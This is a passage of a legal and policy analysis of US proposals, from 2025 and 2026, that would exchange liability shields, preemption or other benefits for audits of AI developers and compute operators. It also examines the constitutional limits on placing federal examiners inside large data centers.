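Several recent proposals would have given AI developers legal protection in exchange for private audits or published safety information. California's SB 813 began as one of the most generous. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

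The committee's staff objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. They also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually take opposite sides on lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

The protection from lawsuits weakened as the bill moved forward. An intermediate version, listed in BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, replaced the complete defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. By July 2026 the bill mainly set up a state commission to write audit standards, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*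 (2026).

Governor Newsom signed a still narrower version on September 9. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show a good audit to a jury, but it could probably have done that without the law.

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes while using their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish up-to-date information about how its model works and where it fails. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

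Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed something closer to supervision. A public commission would license private regulators, and developers could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, victims could not sue those developers over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private regulator's license, every developer that used that regulator would lose its protection, which should discourage developers from choosing a lenient regulator.

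Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People don't sue the phone company when a swindler makes a call, and he argues that AI developers need similar treatment because people can misuse intelligence in almost limitless ways. The comparison fits compute operators even better than developers. But if courts already tend to see operators as they see phone companies, Congress has less to offer them in exchange for supervision.

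Illinois considered a much broader shield in 2026. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers, the firms that build the most advanced models, from liability for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or for more than $1 billion in property damage. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that developers would have had to publish a safety plan and would have remained liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly. According to BillTrack50, they could also have met the bill's requirements by accepting the European Union's safety rules or reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

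OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered near total protection in exchange for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that companies in highly dangerous businesses are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Price-Anderson makes the nuclear industry pay for the first $16 billion of damage. SB 3444 would have done the reverse by protecting careless developers only when the harm was large, so a developer would have had to pay for injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100.

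Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill that requires audits, SB 315, without passing SB 3444's liability shield. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

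| Proposal | Protection | Would it cover a firm that only rents out chips? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version | Complete defense if the model is certified | Possibly | Removed before passage |
| RISE Act | Immunity for professionals' mistakes with AI | No | Not enacted |
| Ball's plan | No liability for misuse by others | No | Not enacted |
| SB 3444 | No liability for the largest harms | No | Passed over for SB 315 |

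SB 813 is the uncertain case because, by the Senate committee's summary, the defense depended on whether the model had a certificate, not on who the defendant was. An operator might have been able to use its customer's certificate without letting an auditor into its own data center. A law protecting compute operators would have to make that protection conditional on an examination of the operator.

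### Is preemption worth more?

Congress could also offer to preempt state AI laws. National banks get some protection from state law as part of their charter, and AI developers have asked for a single national standard. Preemption differs from a liability shield because it can remove a state's regulations and still let injured people sue.

The main bargain proposed in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, says that states could still regulate how people use AI and victims could still bring ordinary lawsuits.

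In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. The auditors would check each developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit requirement would also expire after three years. The auditors would be immune from claims over models they had audited, but the summary lists no such immunity for developers.

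The draft would do very little for a compute operator. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could preempt the three state laws on frontier developers, but those laws don't regulate a company that only rents out chips. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Preemption would become more valuable to operators if a large state revived the idea.

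Operators worry more about state and local rules on land, electricity and water. A federal law that overrode local votes against data centers might be worth billions of dollars to them. But the White House's March 2026 preemption proposal would not override states' zoning laws, including their power over where data centers go, according to KPMG's *AI*. The proposal would stop states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, so it would partly shield developers from liability.

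Preemption is also hard to use as leverage over a particular firm. Under the House draft, a small developer with no duty to hire auditors would be free of the same state laws as a large one. If a large developer refused an audit, the government could fine it but could not bring the state laws back for that developer alone. Congress could change this by preempting state law only for firms with a current examination.

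The federal government has also tried to give developers similar relief without asking for anything in return. In December 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered too burdensome. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes xAI's April lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined xAI's side, and a court soon blocked the law. By June, Colorado lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement. A developer that expects the government to defeat state laws in court has less reason to accept auditors in exchange for preemption.

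Congress has been unwilling to preempt state AI laws without getting something in return. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House draft added duties and shortened the period to three years, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper reports. In late June it still had no backing from the leaders of either chamber, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

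Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argued that the draft would take away states' tools before the federal safeguards meant to replace them existed. It also criticized the draft for not addressing fraud, discrimination or AI companions. The timing is a serious problem, but the second criticism is a weaker argument against preemption, because states could still pass laws about how people use AI.

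### What the developers asked for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal AI regulation in June 2026. All three develop frontier models, and Google is also one of the largest compute operators.

| Company | State laws | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preempt laws on the same frontier safety risks once a full federal framework is in place | No "blanket safe harbors" |
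| Anthropic | Preempt only if the federal rules are rigorous, and then narrowly | Following federal rules should give no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability |
| Google | Federal government should lead on national security; no explicit preemption clause | None requested |

OpenAI's position had changed since April, when it supported SB 3444, but it still left room for some legal protection. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that ruling out blanket safe harbors doesn't settle what standard of care applies. A court might still treat compliance with the federal rules as evidence that a developer had been careful, or a statute might grant a partial safe harbor.

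Khan's main concern is that Congress would preempt state laws before the federal government was ready to supervise developers. Congress can preempt state law in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the risks the federal system is supposed to control. Developers could therefore get protection from state laws years before federal supervision was ready. OpenAI's plan does call for a complete framework before preemption, so the danger is mainly that Congress would pass preemption first because it is easier. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the supervisor had finished its first round of examinations.

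Anthropic (2026) went furthest in protecting the states' powers. It would preempt state law only in areas that Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and would settle doubtful cases in favor of the states. A developer would face fewer conflicting safety rules, but could still lose a lawsuit even if it had followed every federal requirement.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, similar to the one that polices stockbrokers. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe objected to the company's influence over which harms the rules would address. Google's plan covers at length how data centers should get their power, but its proposed regulator would oversee frontier developers, not compute operators.

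None of the three plans includes a request for a broad liability shield. The companies may value one more than they admit, since asking for immunity looks bad. But politicians who offered one would find it difficult to explain to voters why they were giving AI companies more than the companies had publicly requested.

### Would a shield make operators careless?

Deposit insurance makes depositors less watchful, and a liability shield could similarly make an operator less careful. In an invented example, thieves have a 0.3 percent chance each year of stealing a model from an operator and causing $10 billion of harm. Better security would cost $5 million a year and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so the security is worth buying. The table assumes at first that courts would always make the operator pay for the harm.

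| Operator's maximum liability | What better security saves the operator ($ million a year) | Does it buy the security? | Value of the shield to the operator ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| $6 billion | 6 | Yes | 8 |
| $1 billion | 1 | No | 22 |
| None | 0 | No | 25 |

The last column compares the operator's total cost with the $25 million it would pay under unlimited liability ($20 million in expected damages and $5 million for security). If supervision costs $20 million a year, as in the earlier examples, a $6 billion cap leaves the operator with a financial reason to buy the security but saves it too little to cover supervision. A $1 billion cap saves enough to cover supervision but removes the financial reason to buy the security.

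Examiners could solve this by ordering the operator to buy the security. Bank supervisors make up for the effects of deposit insurance in the same way, and the approach resembles Burger's point about nuclear licensing. Such an order would give the shield a good connection to the risk, which is the last of the five tests. But with a $1 billion cap, the operator would then pay $2 million in expected damages, $5 million for security and $20 million for supervision, which is $2 million more than it paid with no cap and no examiners. Complete immunity would only let it break even.

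Now suppose that courts would make the operator pay only one time in ten, which may be closer to the truth. Its expected damages without the better security are then $3 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy that security even with unlimited liability. A complete shield would weaken its incentives little further, but would be worth only $3 million a year. Real firms would pay somewhat more to avoid legal fees and the small chance of a ruinous verdict. But most of a shield's value to an operator comes from people who would otherwise have collected damages, so a shield that is valuable to the operator will harm victims.

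Mandatory insurance would help most with smaller operators. A company worth $2 billion can't pay for $10 billion of harm, so bankruptcy already limits its liability. If it had to carry $6 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged less for better security, it would have a reason to improve its security. To set that price, the insurer would need to judge the risk, but insurers have little experience with stolen model weights. In January 2026, a major supplier of standard insurance contracts introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

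The nuclear industry's pool gives companies a reason to watch one another, because an owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up an institute that sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another. A similar pool could work for compute operators because a few large firms own most of the chips. But those firms compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study their security.

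Withdrawing protection from operators that behave badly would keep some pressure on them, but how much depends on how bad their conduct must be before they lose it. Under SB 3444, a developer that was merely careless would have kept its protection. Ball's plan would withdraw protection in cases of gross negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness in many states, but would keep it for ordinary mistakes.

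Examination could make gross negligence easier to prove. If examiners had told an operator in writing to fix an unprotected server, and it had done nothing for a year before thieves used that server, a court could easily find the operator grossly negligent. Because every written finding would put its protection at risk, the operator would have a strong reason to fix problems promptly, but also a reason to fight each finding and tell examiners as little as possible. Bank examination reports are confidential partly to keep conversations between banks and examiners candid, so Congress would have to decide whether victims' lawyers could see the findings about a data center.

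## Could US law impose supervision with nothing in return?

Export authorizations, faster grid connections and protection from lawsuits would each be hard to trade for supervision, so Congress might prefer to require supervision without offering anything in return. It mostly can, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and a business has no general right to be paid for obeying the rules.

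Federal inspectors make unannounced visits to every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Department of Agriculture inspectors work inside slaughterhouses whenever the plants are killing animals. Neither mine owners nor meat companies get deposit insurance, central-bank loans or a federal charter in return.

Large data centers almost certainly fall within Congress's power too. A company that rents chips to customers in other states is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. A developer that uses its own cluster might argue that it sells no computing power. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market.

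The harder legal questions concern what the examiners do once Congress has sent them. Suppose a new law puts two resident examiners in every American cluster that can perform 100 quintillion operations a second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. The examiners have a permanent office in the building, may read any record and question any employee, and report to a federal agency. Operators get nothing in return for cooperating, and any that refuse owe $1 million a day from the moment they refuse.

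### When would the examiners need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. The leading case on routine inspections is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the employee area of Bill Barlow's electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He didn't, so Barlow sent him away.

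The Court held, by five votes to three, that Barlow could insist on a warrant. It rejected the government's argument that companies in interstate commerce had long been subject to close federal supervision of working conditions. It added that doing business across state lines amounts to voluntary consent only in "the most fictional sense", since few firms can avoid it.

However, the Court made the warrant easy to get. An agency can get one without suspecting the firm of anything, by showing a judge that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, based for example on where an industry's employees work and how often each area needs inspecting. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

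A law that covers every cluster above a certain size is about as neutral as a plan can be. The difficulty is stationing inspectors on site permanently, because the Court expected the owner to learn from the warrant what the inspector was looking for and where the search would stop. A judge might well approve an examination of several weeks every year, but would probably hesitate to let two officials stay indefinitely and look at whatever they liked.

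The government can search businesses in some industries without a warrant because it regulates those industries so closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen vehicles. The Court set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need to inspect without warrants, and the law must limit inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant.

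The Supreme Court made this exception for closely regulated industries harder to use in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4. It counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of cases: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

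The city had pointed to the licenses, taxes and sanitary rules that hotels already faced. The Court replied, citing a brief from Google, that rules like these apply to so many businesses that almost any firm would qualify. Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting the exception.

Compute operators probably don't qualify today either, since the export, environmental and building rules they follow also bind many other firms. But Congress could change that over time. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a quarry company objected that stone quarries, unlike underground mines, had no long history of federal regulation. The Supreme Court held that the pervasiveness and regularity of the regulation matter, not only its age. If age were the only test, it reasoned, Congress could never authorize warrantless inspections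 of a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power.

To use this argument, Congress would need detailed security rules and regular examinations for large clusters, along with good evidence that the clusters are dangerous. It would also need to limit the examiners' discretion. The Los Angeles law failed partly because officers could pick any hotel and return as often as they liked. The imagined law treats all large clusters alike, but it gives examiners as much freedom inside the building as the Los Angeles law gave officers.

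A license might slightly strengthen the legal case for imposing supervision. In the Barlow case, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that people in licensed trades "accept the burdens as well as the benefits of their trade", which is close to the charter bargain. But a license does not settle the matter, because every business in Los Angeles needs one, as the Court noted in the hotel case.

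Kansas licenses dog kennels and can suspend the license of an owner who refuses an inspection. A couple who train bird dogs at their homestead challenged the law, which also requires them to make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, according to animallaw.info. A district court dismissed the case, but in 2024 the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court revived their Fourth Amendment claim.

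### Records are easier to get than entry

Much of an examiner's work is reading records, which a government can demand without entering the building. It can subpoena them, and a firm that objects can go before a neutral official before it faces any penalty. In the hotel case, the Supreme Court indicated that this process would have been enough. An officer could issue the subpoena on a simple form, without suspecting wrongdoing, and most hotels would comply. The Court cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

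The imagined law has the same fault as the Los Angeles one, because the fine begins as soon as the operator refuses to hand over its records. If the fine began only after a judge had rejected the operator's objection, the demand for records would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

A subpoena can be very broad. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt companies to report on how they were obeying an earlier order about prices. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency could demand information even out of "official curiosity", as long as the demand was within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry.

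Jackson also linked privileges to oversight. He argued that corporations have less right to privacy than people do because the government lets them exist as artificial entities and trade between states. "Favors from government often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation," he wrote. But every corporation that trades between states enjoys these favors, and compute operators already have them. If these favors are enough to justify demands for information, Congress doesn't need to add another.

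The Court repeated Jackson's remark in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), when it upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. It also reasoned more narrowly that the banks were parties to the transactions and that officials still needed legal process to see the records banks kept. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

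A compute operator is likewise a party to each rental. A law that made operators identify large customers, keep records and report very large training runs would look a lot like the banking law. Requiring reports on every customer would be legally riskier. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their city listings every month, finding that the city did not need so much data.

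Customers may have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer could not use the Fourth Amendment to keep the bank's records of his account from the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply that rule to records of where a person's phone had been. A compute operator's customer lists and bills probably fall under *Miller*. Courts are much more likely to protect what a customer stores on rented machines, such as training data or model weights.

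Another obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prohibits companies that offer storage or computing services to the public from giving customers' files or account records to the government without legal process or consent. Congress would have to write an exception for examiners. With that exception and subpoena power, examiners could do much of their work without entering a company's premises.

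### What does a charter add?

A government has an older power over the corporations it creates. In English law, bishops could "visit", or inspect, church institutions, and founders could visit the colleges and charities they had set up. American courts applied this idea to business by treating a legislature as the visitor of the corporations it had chartered, so it could inspect their affairs without first suspecting a violation.

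Federal law generally reserves this "visitorial" power over national banks to federal officials. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for private lending data to see whether they discriminated. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices of the Supreme Court, held that New York could sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law, but could not demand its records on the state's own authority, as a supervisor can at any time. To get them, the state would have to file a case and follow the court's rules.

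A charter gives the government that issues it extra power as the corporation's visitor. Compute operators mostly have state charters, from states such as Delaware and Washington, so the federal government is not their visitor. But the practical difference is fairly small. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could examine a state-chartered corporation's papers to check that it was obeying federal law in interstate commerce, and that the corporation could not claim the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Congress could require federal charters for compute operators, but that would be a drastic way to get powers it could mostly get through an ordinary statute. *Cuomo* interpreted a banking law, so it doesn't settle how much inspection the Fourth Amendment would allow a new visitor.

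### Does an examiner's presence take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the Supreme Court (2021) applied this to a right of entry. California let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, six to three, that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out, even though the organizers came only part of the time. A full-time resident examiner would spend about 2,000 hours a year in a data center, compared with the 360 hours a year that organizers could spend on a farm.

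The Court made exceptions that could save most inspection laws. Owners have never had the right to refuse a reasonable search, so a search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment takes no property from them. If examiners enter with a valid warrant, that therefore resolves much of the property problem too.

Another exception covers access that the government requires in return for a permit, license or other benefit. The dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, worried that many inspection laws might not fit. The imagined law is not tied to a permit or license, and a post on Lewis & Clark Law School's Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog argues that such laws could be open to challenge.

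The labor law scholar Benjamin Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as also allowing access that protects the public from a risk. The opinion supports him, because it distinguished the union rule from safety inspections on the ground that the rule had no connection to "any benefit provided to agricultural employers or any risk posed to the public". On this reading, the government could send examiners to protect model weights from theft without giving the operator a benefit in return. But Sachs's argument rests largely on a brief passage that a later court could read more narrowly.

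The permanent office is the weakest part of the imagined law. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a thin cable and two small boxes on her roof. The Court warned that if the state could avoid paying by calling this a condition of being a landlord, it could also "requisition a certain number of apartments as permanent government offices", and a room reserved for examiners is almost exactly such an office.

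The remedy is money, and the amount would be small. If the office took up 1,000 square feet and similar space rented for $60 a square foot per year, the government would owe $60,000 a year. It could not reduce that amount by arguing that supervision helps the operator win customers' trust. According to *Takings Clause*, a law-firm summary of a 2015 case about raisins, the Court measured compensation by market value and refused to subtract the program's supposed benefits.

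### Pesticides and raisins

If permission to do business counts as a benefit, Congress could require a license for large clusters and make accepting examiners a condition of the license. The operator would receive only the right to keep operating. Two Supreme Court cases support different answers on whether this would work.

The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide makers, which must register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit safety data. The EPA could use one company's data to judge another's product and could make some of it public. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the EPA had taken them depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

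| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would later use or disclosure by the EPA be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto didn't get adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited protection, with the limits stated in advance | No, if the EPA kept to the stated terms |

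In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data for "the economic advantages of a registration". The Court rejected the company's argument that these terms were an unconstitutional condition. It considered permission to sell pesticides enough of a benefit, partly because pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation.

The government tried the same argument before the Supreme Court in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a program meant to keep raisin prices stable, growers had to give the government 47 percent of their crop in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused and turned away the trucks the government sent to collect the raisins, so the government fined them about $680,000.

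The government contended that the Hornes had chosen to sell raisins and could have grown something else. In *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights litigation group, recounts an exchange at oral argument. Justice Scalia asked whether selling raisins across state lines was really a benefit the government could give or withhold, and the government's lawyer agreed that it was.

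The Court rejected this argument. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished Monsanto's case by writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack", as Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015) explains. Under this distinction, permission to do something hazardous can count as a benefit, but permission to sell ordinary goods can't.

This fits awkwardly with Jackson's 1950 remark that interstate commerce is a privilege. The likely explanation is that Jackson was defending a demand for information, while the raisin program took almost half of a family's crop. An examiner who reads a file and keeps it confidential is closer to Jackson's case. Monsanto's trade secrets were valuable because competitors didn't have them, so an examiner who doesn't reveal them leaves most of that value intact.

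A court might have to decide whether large AI clusters are more like pesticides or raisins. The government could argue that the clusters can train models capable of helping someone attack a power grid, and that Congress is entitled to restrict them. Operators would reply that renting out computers is an ordinary business, that any danger comes from what a few customers do, and that they built their data centers lawfully before anyone required a license. A court would probably take specific findings by Congress seriously, but be more suspicious of a license that seemed to exist only to give the government something to trade.

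The license in Wills's proposal is easier to defend, because it would restrict the risky activity itself, training a very large model. But courts sometimes strike down regulations even when the product is dangerous. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report their ingredients, because the state could publish the lists and destroy the companies' trade secrets.

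### Attaching examiners to a real benefit

Suppose Congress instead drops the requirement and offers long leases on federal sites to operators that accept the two examiners. An operator could still refuse the examiners and build on private land.

The main limit on such an offer is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. It bars the government from withholding a benefit to punish people for using a constitutional right or to pressure them into giving it up, even if the government could have refused the benefit for other reasons. Without the doctrine, a government that controlled enough benefits could use them to get people to give up rights it was not allowed to override.

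The doctrine once protected businesses from regulation itself. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), California would let a trucking firm use the public highways for its business only if it accepted regulation as a common carrier, a company that must serve everyone. The Supreme Court sided with the firm, which hauled fruit for a single customer. But that decision depended on a broad right to economic freedom that the Court abandoned in the 1930s. An operator today would have to show that the condition required it to give up a more specific right, such as the right to insist on a warrant.

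Firms can agree to give up that right in a contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. The Court held that he could not later object to the inspection, although it set the judgment aside the following year for other reasons. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Court went further and let New York stop a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit. Since the Court allowed that condition for a family in need, it would probably allow a similar one for a cloud company seeking a lease.

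The Court is stricter when a government uses a land permit to get property. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to build a larger house on the beach. The commission worried that the house would block the view from the road, but the permit condition it set was a public path along the sand behind the house. The Court found that this condition lacked an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the reason for restricting the house, because the path did nothing for the view.

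*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a test of proportion. An Oregon city let a store owner expand only if she gave up land for drainage and a bicycle path. Flooding and traffic were connected to a bigger store, but the city had not shown that its demand was roughly proportional to the effect of the expansion. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to permits denied because the owner refused the condition, and to demands for money. Since *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the tests also apply to conditions set by legislation.

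All four cases arose in land use, where officials can hold up a valuable project until the owner gives them something unrelated. It isn't certain how far the tests apply outside land use. But in the farm case, the Supreme Court applied the same framework to licenses and registrations, and expected ordinary health and safety inspections to pass easily.

A lease with resident examiners would probably pass as well. The government has a good reason not to lease a site to an operator that can't protect model weights, and the examiners would check whether the operator can. Two officials are a small burden beside a data center that costs tens of billions of dollars. Their office would no longer be a problem, since the government, as landlord, can keep a room in its own building. The government would have more trouble demanding entry to the operator's private data centers in other states, because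 that condition would reach far beyond the property it leased.

The other benefits vary a great deal on these tests.

| Benefit | Can an operator realistically decline it? | Connection to examining security and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of a federal site | Yes, by building on private land | Strong at that site |
| Chip export authorization | Yes, if it builds only where no license is needed | Strong for the exported chips, weaker for sites in the United States |
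| Tax deduction for chips | Yes, at a high price | Loose, though Congress has wide freedom over tax breaks |
| Grid connection | Only if it can generate its own power | Weak, because refusing a connection protects the grid and not model weights |
| License to run a large cluster | No, unless it leaves the business | Depends on whether a court accepts that the cluster is dangerous |

An operator can waive its own rights but not its customers'. Suppose a developer rents chips at one of the leased sites and an examiner copies the developer's model weights. Because the developer never signed the lease, it could still bring its own claim, unless its rental contract disclosed the examiners' role and it agreed to admit them.

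### Reports and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A law that requires the operator to write new reports may compel speech, but having an examiner read existing records does not.

Requiring confidential factual reports is the legally safest form of supervision. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment adviser objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it managed. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement, stressing that the adviser was reporting to the agency and not to the public. On the same basis, the government could probably require compute operators to report the number of chips they run, the names of their large customers and any break-ins.

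Requiring companies to give opinions is riskier. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws about online companies. One would have made social media platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other would have made companies assess how their products could harm children and report on it to the state. A law that required operators to rate how dangerous their customers' models were could face the same objection.

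Offering operators a benefit in return would not help much here, because courts are especially wary of conditions that tell people what to say. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The simplest solution is for operators to supply the facts and for examiners to write the assessment.

### Drafting the law to survive

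The mining law has a tested procedure for handling refused inspections. Inspectors don't need a warrant, but they can't enter by force. If a mine owner refuses entry, the government has to ask a federal court for an order, and the owner can raise objections there. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, the Supreme Court counted this procedure in the law's favor. A compute law could use the same procedure for entry and let operators challenge a demand for records before any fine began. For some fines, the agency might also have to persuade a jury, since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the penalties that agencies can impose in their own tribunals.

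Each objection from an operator would delay the government by a few days, and an operator can delete a data center's logs in seconds. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotels that might falsify their registers. The Supreme Court answered that officers could get a warrant without notice or, if they had reason to suspect tampering, guard the register until a hearing. Congress could also require operators to keep protected copies of their logs, which would make a delay much less harmful to an examination.

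Limits on who sees the information also matter. Courts allow routine inspections without evidence of wrongdoing partly because their main purpose is not to catch criminals. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. The Supreme Court held that the tests were unreasonable searches if the patients had not consented. If compute examiners routinely passed customer records to prosecutors, a court might hold their inspections to the stricter rules for criminal searches.

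Banking law already contains some of the protections that a compute law would need. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for reports on bank examinations, and a bank can show its lawyers' advice to an examiner without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue. Neither rule covers data centers. Congress could add both, along with an explicit promise to keep trade secrets confidential. Under the Monsanto decision, the government might have to pay for the damage if it later broke that promise.

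An agency also needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance based on vague language in an old statute. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI could have faced this objection. It required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, using the same threshold as the imagined law. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the Act authorized the reporting requirement.

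A statute that specified the threshold, the examiners' powers and the limits on those powers would avoid that dispute, as well as a fight like MetLife's over which firms to supervise. A benefit can't replace these provisions, because an operator that had accepted a generous tax break could still sue if its examiners demanded something Congress had never authorized.

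## Which version could win and keep political support?

With careful drafting, Congress could probably write a lawful statute that sends examiners into large data centers, whether or not operators get a benefit in return. Passing the statute would be harder. The legal scholars Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress passes too few laws against future harms, because of its own procedures and the incentives of legislators and industry. The laws of this kind that it does pass tend to follow a disaster, such as a financial crisis.

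In the fall of 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers repeatedly asked for regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and by early December there was still no new federal law. The plans under discussion differ widely in what they would require of companies, but none would give companies much. Most are about AI developers, so their effect on compute operators has to be inferred.

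### A charter that gives only permission

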